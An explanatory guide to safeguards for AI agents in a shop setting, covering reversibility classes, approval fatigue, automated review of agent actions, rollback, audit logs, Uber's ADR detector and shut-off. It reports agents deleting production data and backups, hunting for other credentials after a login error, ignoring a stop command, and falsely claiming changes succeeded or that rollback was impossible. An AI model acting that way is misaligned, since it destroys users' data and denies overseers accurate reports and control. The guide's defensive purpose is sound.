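In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The table adds examples from the shop.

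| Class | Example at the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a ticket | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Saving a draft reply, or editing an internal note that has a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | Paying a supplier who will return a mistaken payment for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Deleting a record that only the hosting company can restore | Ask every time |
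| R4, irreversible | Emailing a customer, or deleting the only copy of a record | Never act alone |

An action can be undone only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, deleting a message from a customer's inbox doesn't undo it if the customer has already read it.

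The same action can therefore change class over time. The shop can reverse the address change from ticket 4417 while the parcel is still in the warehouse. Once the parcel has left for the thief's house, correcting the address doesn't bring it back. A reversible action can still do serious harm. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers spent more than a day without the system that runs their business.

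Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, putting 62% in class R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others were stricter. The ratings differed partly because people disagree about what counts as an outsider seeing a change. MCP's own tool hints can't replace the classes, partly because they can't mark an action as compensable.

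### Does a person's approval protect the system?

A common safeguard is to have a person approve risky actions. This works if the person sees what the agent is actually about to do, understands what it means, and is still paying attention when the approval prompt appears. Evidence suggests that none of these conditions can be relied on.

Users often approve an agent's action without seeing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

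A clearer description of an action helps only if people use it to judge whether the action belongs to the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Although the prompts described every action in plain language, people who had to approve each action separately approved 40% of those that went beyond the request.

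Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. But 35% let the assistant delete the timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

Attention is the weakest of the three. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command for 1,053 paid professional testers, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

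Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed the command even when fresh. They may have been less careful than at work, because they were using a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supports a feature it was introducing. Even so, a company that relies on approval should find out how often its own staff refuse a bad request.

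*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more approval prompts can make a system less safe when reviewers have limited attention. Suppose a shop's agent takes 200 actions a day, 4 of them harmful, and a simple rule flags 20 as risky, including 3 of the harmful ones. An employee who reviews only the flagged actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones stops 2.4 a day on average. If the same employee has to review all 200 and catches only 20% of the harmful ones, the average falls to 0.8. These numbers are invented, but with the others unchanged, reviewing all 200 would be worse at any catch rate below 60%.

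### Fewer prompts, automated review and staged autonomy

One response is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that people do read the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either request confirmation or hand control to a person who corrects the details first.

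The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the designer or operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An approval prompt can also show the steps that would reverse the action. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out these steps and presents them before anyone approves. For ticket 4417, a useful prompt would show the old and new addresses, where the new one came from, and whether a parcel is about to leave.

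An approval rule that catches more harmful actions may also prompt people slightly more often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a rule that requires approval for changes to data and, once the agent has read data, for outgoing messages and web requests. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 under a rule that covered only changes to data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of prompts from 1,895 to 1,904. The replay doesn't show whether a person would have approved the actions.

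Users could also set standing rules in advance. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still went to prompts. This group averaged 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it let through more of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 such actions that ran, people had approved 133. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a full experiment.

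Automated review replaces the person for routine actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the method:

1. Actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. A model checks every other action quickly and, if in doubt, flags it. This stage alone wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. The model examines the flagged actions again with more reasoning, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%.
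4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the process ends if nobody is there.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the tools' results, which might contain hidden instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers were shown. The testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

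The review did worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The shop would face the same difficulty, because "Handle ticket 4417" leaves unclear whether the employee wants an address changed. A reviewer that never receives the ticket can't tell whether the customer supplied the new address or the agent made it up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

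The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages and narrowing it again after failures. The shop's agent could begin by drafting address changes for employees to make, then make changes with their approval, and finally make reversible changes without approval. The shop shouldn't move to the next stage just because employees keep clicking "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. Carefully checking a random sample of changes gives better evidence, but the sample has to be large. If the shop checks 300 changes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 1%.

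### Dry runs, staged writes and backups

In a dry run, a tool reports what an action would change without changing anything. For PocketOS, the report might have read "1 production volume and all its backups". A staged write also saves the proposed change so it can be applied later. Railway's website collects changes this way, displays the differences, and applies them only when the user deploys them. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system doesn't send the instruction until the required approval exists.

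A soft delete hides data at once and erases it later, which gives people time to notice a mistake. As Railway found, it protects data only when the method of deletion uses it, so the receiving system should apply it to every delete request, however the request arrives. The delay also has to be long enough, since a 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening may close before anyone returns to work.

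Some actions take effect immediately and need a compensating action, which offsets an earlier step instead of erasing it. Database researchers described the idea in 1987 as the saga pattern. A long task consists of steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, and each step has a compensating action *c*. If the task fails after step *k*, the system runs

*c*ₖ, *c*ₖ₋₁, …, *c*₁

Suppose the shop's agent reserves a replacement item, refunds the delivery charge, and then fails to book a courier. The system would reverse the refund first and then release the item. *POLAR* describes two research systems that apply this approach to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions, which undo earlier steps, when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS records the agent's actions and has a separate agent undo them.

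Resetting an agent is much easier than undoing its effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always remove text from an agent's context but can reverse only some outside changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments.

Undoing an agent's mistake can destroy other people's later work. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. Every time, this erased the later edit along with the agent's mistake. A safer method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. These were small tests with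 invented files, but a shop would have the same problem if it restored last night's customer database to correct one address, because it would lose every order placed since.

No credential the agent can find should be able to delete the backups. One way to ensure this is to keep them in a separate account with its own login. The shop should also practise restoring them. Lemkin had a working rollback and Railway had off-site copies, but neither Lemkin nor Crane knew at the time that the data was recoverable.

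### Reading the record back

Agents sometimes report that they have changed a record when the change failed. All 19 models in the simulated company made some kind of false claim. The application can check the record before anyone relies on the agent's report. For example, after an agent tries to update a customer's address, ordinary code can read the address from the database and compare it with the one the agent meant to save. If they match, the application writes the confirmation itself; otherwise, it reports a failure, regardless of what the model wrote.

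The code should read from the system of record, not a copy that may lag behind. For a payment, it should look for the transaction in the payment system, since a message that the request was received doesn't mean money has moved. A read-back confirms only that the system saved the intended value, so the check will pass even if that value was the thief's address.

The same caution applies when an agent reports that something is impossible. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, and a person who checked the documentation or asked the hosting company would have had a better answer.

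### What the log has to hold

When a customer complains about a missing parcel, the shop has to find out whether an employee or an agent changed the address. It can't tell from a log that contains only the employee's name, which is one reason to give each agent its own identity. Railway's system accepted the PocketOS deletion just as it would have accepted a command from a person or an automated script, because agents could use the same kind of token.

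Sure lists what a record of an agent's action should contain. For ticket 4417, it could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | The support agent, acting for a named employee |
| Authority | What the agent and the employee were allowed to do at that moment |
| Policy | The rule that applied, and its version |
| Evidence | The ticket and the customer record that the agent used |
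| Approval | Who approved the change, or why nobody had to |
| Outcome | The tool called, and the old and new addresses |
| Time | When each step happened |

The rule's version matters because the shop may have changed the rule by the time it investigates. Sure also warns that a log can prove what happened without proving that a control worked. An entry marked "approved" doesn't show that approval came before the change, unless the system records the two events separately.

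The agent must not be able to write to the log, because a mistaken clean-up might erase the only evidence of the mistake. The gateway or the receiving system should write the entries instead. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that deletes firewall logs on request. They recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it.

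### ADR at Uber

Nobody at a large company can read every entry by hand, so Uber uses a system called ADR, which Li and colleagues described in May 2026. By then it had run for more than ten months on over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

ADR examines the sessions in two stages. A cheap model screens each one and closes only those it judges clearly harmless. A stronger model investigates the rest, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies. In the team's test, the first stage settled 41% of tasks, and the average cost was 2.4 cents per task. Without that stage, ADR would have caught 80% of the attacks instead of 67%, but it would have raised two false alarms and cost 29% more.

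Three competing detectors caught between 19% and 40% of the attacks, and each raised 30 to 40 false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. ADR raised none, but it caught only one of the five attacks that abused excessive permissions, the weakness that made the PocketOS deletion possible. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate for this kind of attack.

In daily use, however, 49% of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false. Another 34% were real problems, and 17% were real but harmless, mostly staff testing the company's own security. This is consistent with the test, because zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Li and colleagues add that many false alerts came from long, complicated sessions that the system had passed on as a precaution.

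The most common real problem was exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds that employees or agents had shared outside the company's network, but it often found them too late to prevent the exposure. Uber uses a separate check to block such leaks, which looks for passwords and keys in a prompt before the prompt leaves the computer. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were real. ADR collects data hourly, which would be far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it could alert a company within the 48-hour window that it needs to restore something.

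The records ADR collects are sensitive because they include what employees typed. Uber keeps them for 13 months, removes secrets where possible, and gives access only to security staff.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Telling an agent to stop isn't a reliable way to stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher's agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It carried on when she told it to stop. Her command went to the same model that was making the mistake. A proper shut-off ends the program that runs the agent or blocks its tool calls, so it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

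The shop also has to withdraw the agent's access. This takes effect immediately only if the servers check current permissions on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the shop could suspend all address changes if the agent makes more of them in ten minutes than it normally makes in a day.

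Revoking one token while the agent keeps running may not be enough. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. The PocketOS agent also used a token it had found. It is therefore safer to stop the agent first and then revoke every credential it could have reached.

A sudden stop can leave a task half done. If a shop cuts its agent off after it has issued a refund but before it has cancelled the replacement parcel, the customer gets both. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, because the surrounding systems must have saved earlier states and offer a compensating action for each change. Whoever runs those actions needs a separate credential, since the agent's no longer works. They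 also need the log to find out which steps the agent completed and which customers have already received an email, since the email can't be taken back.
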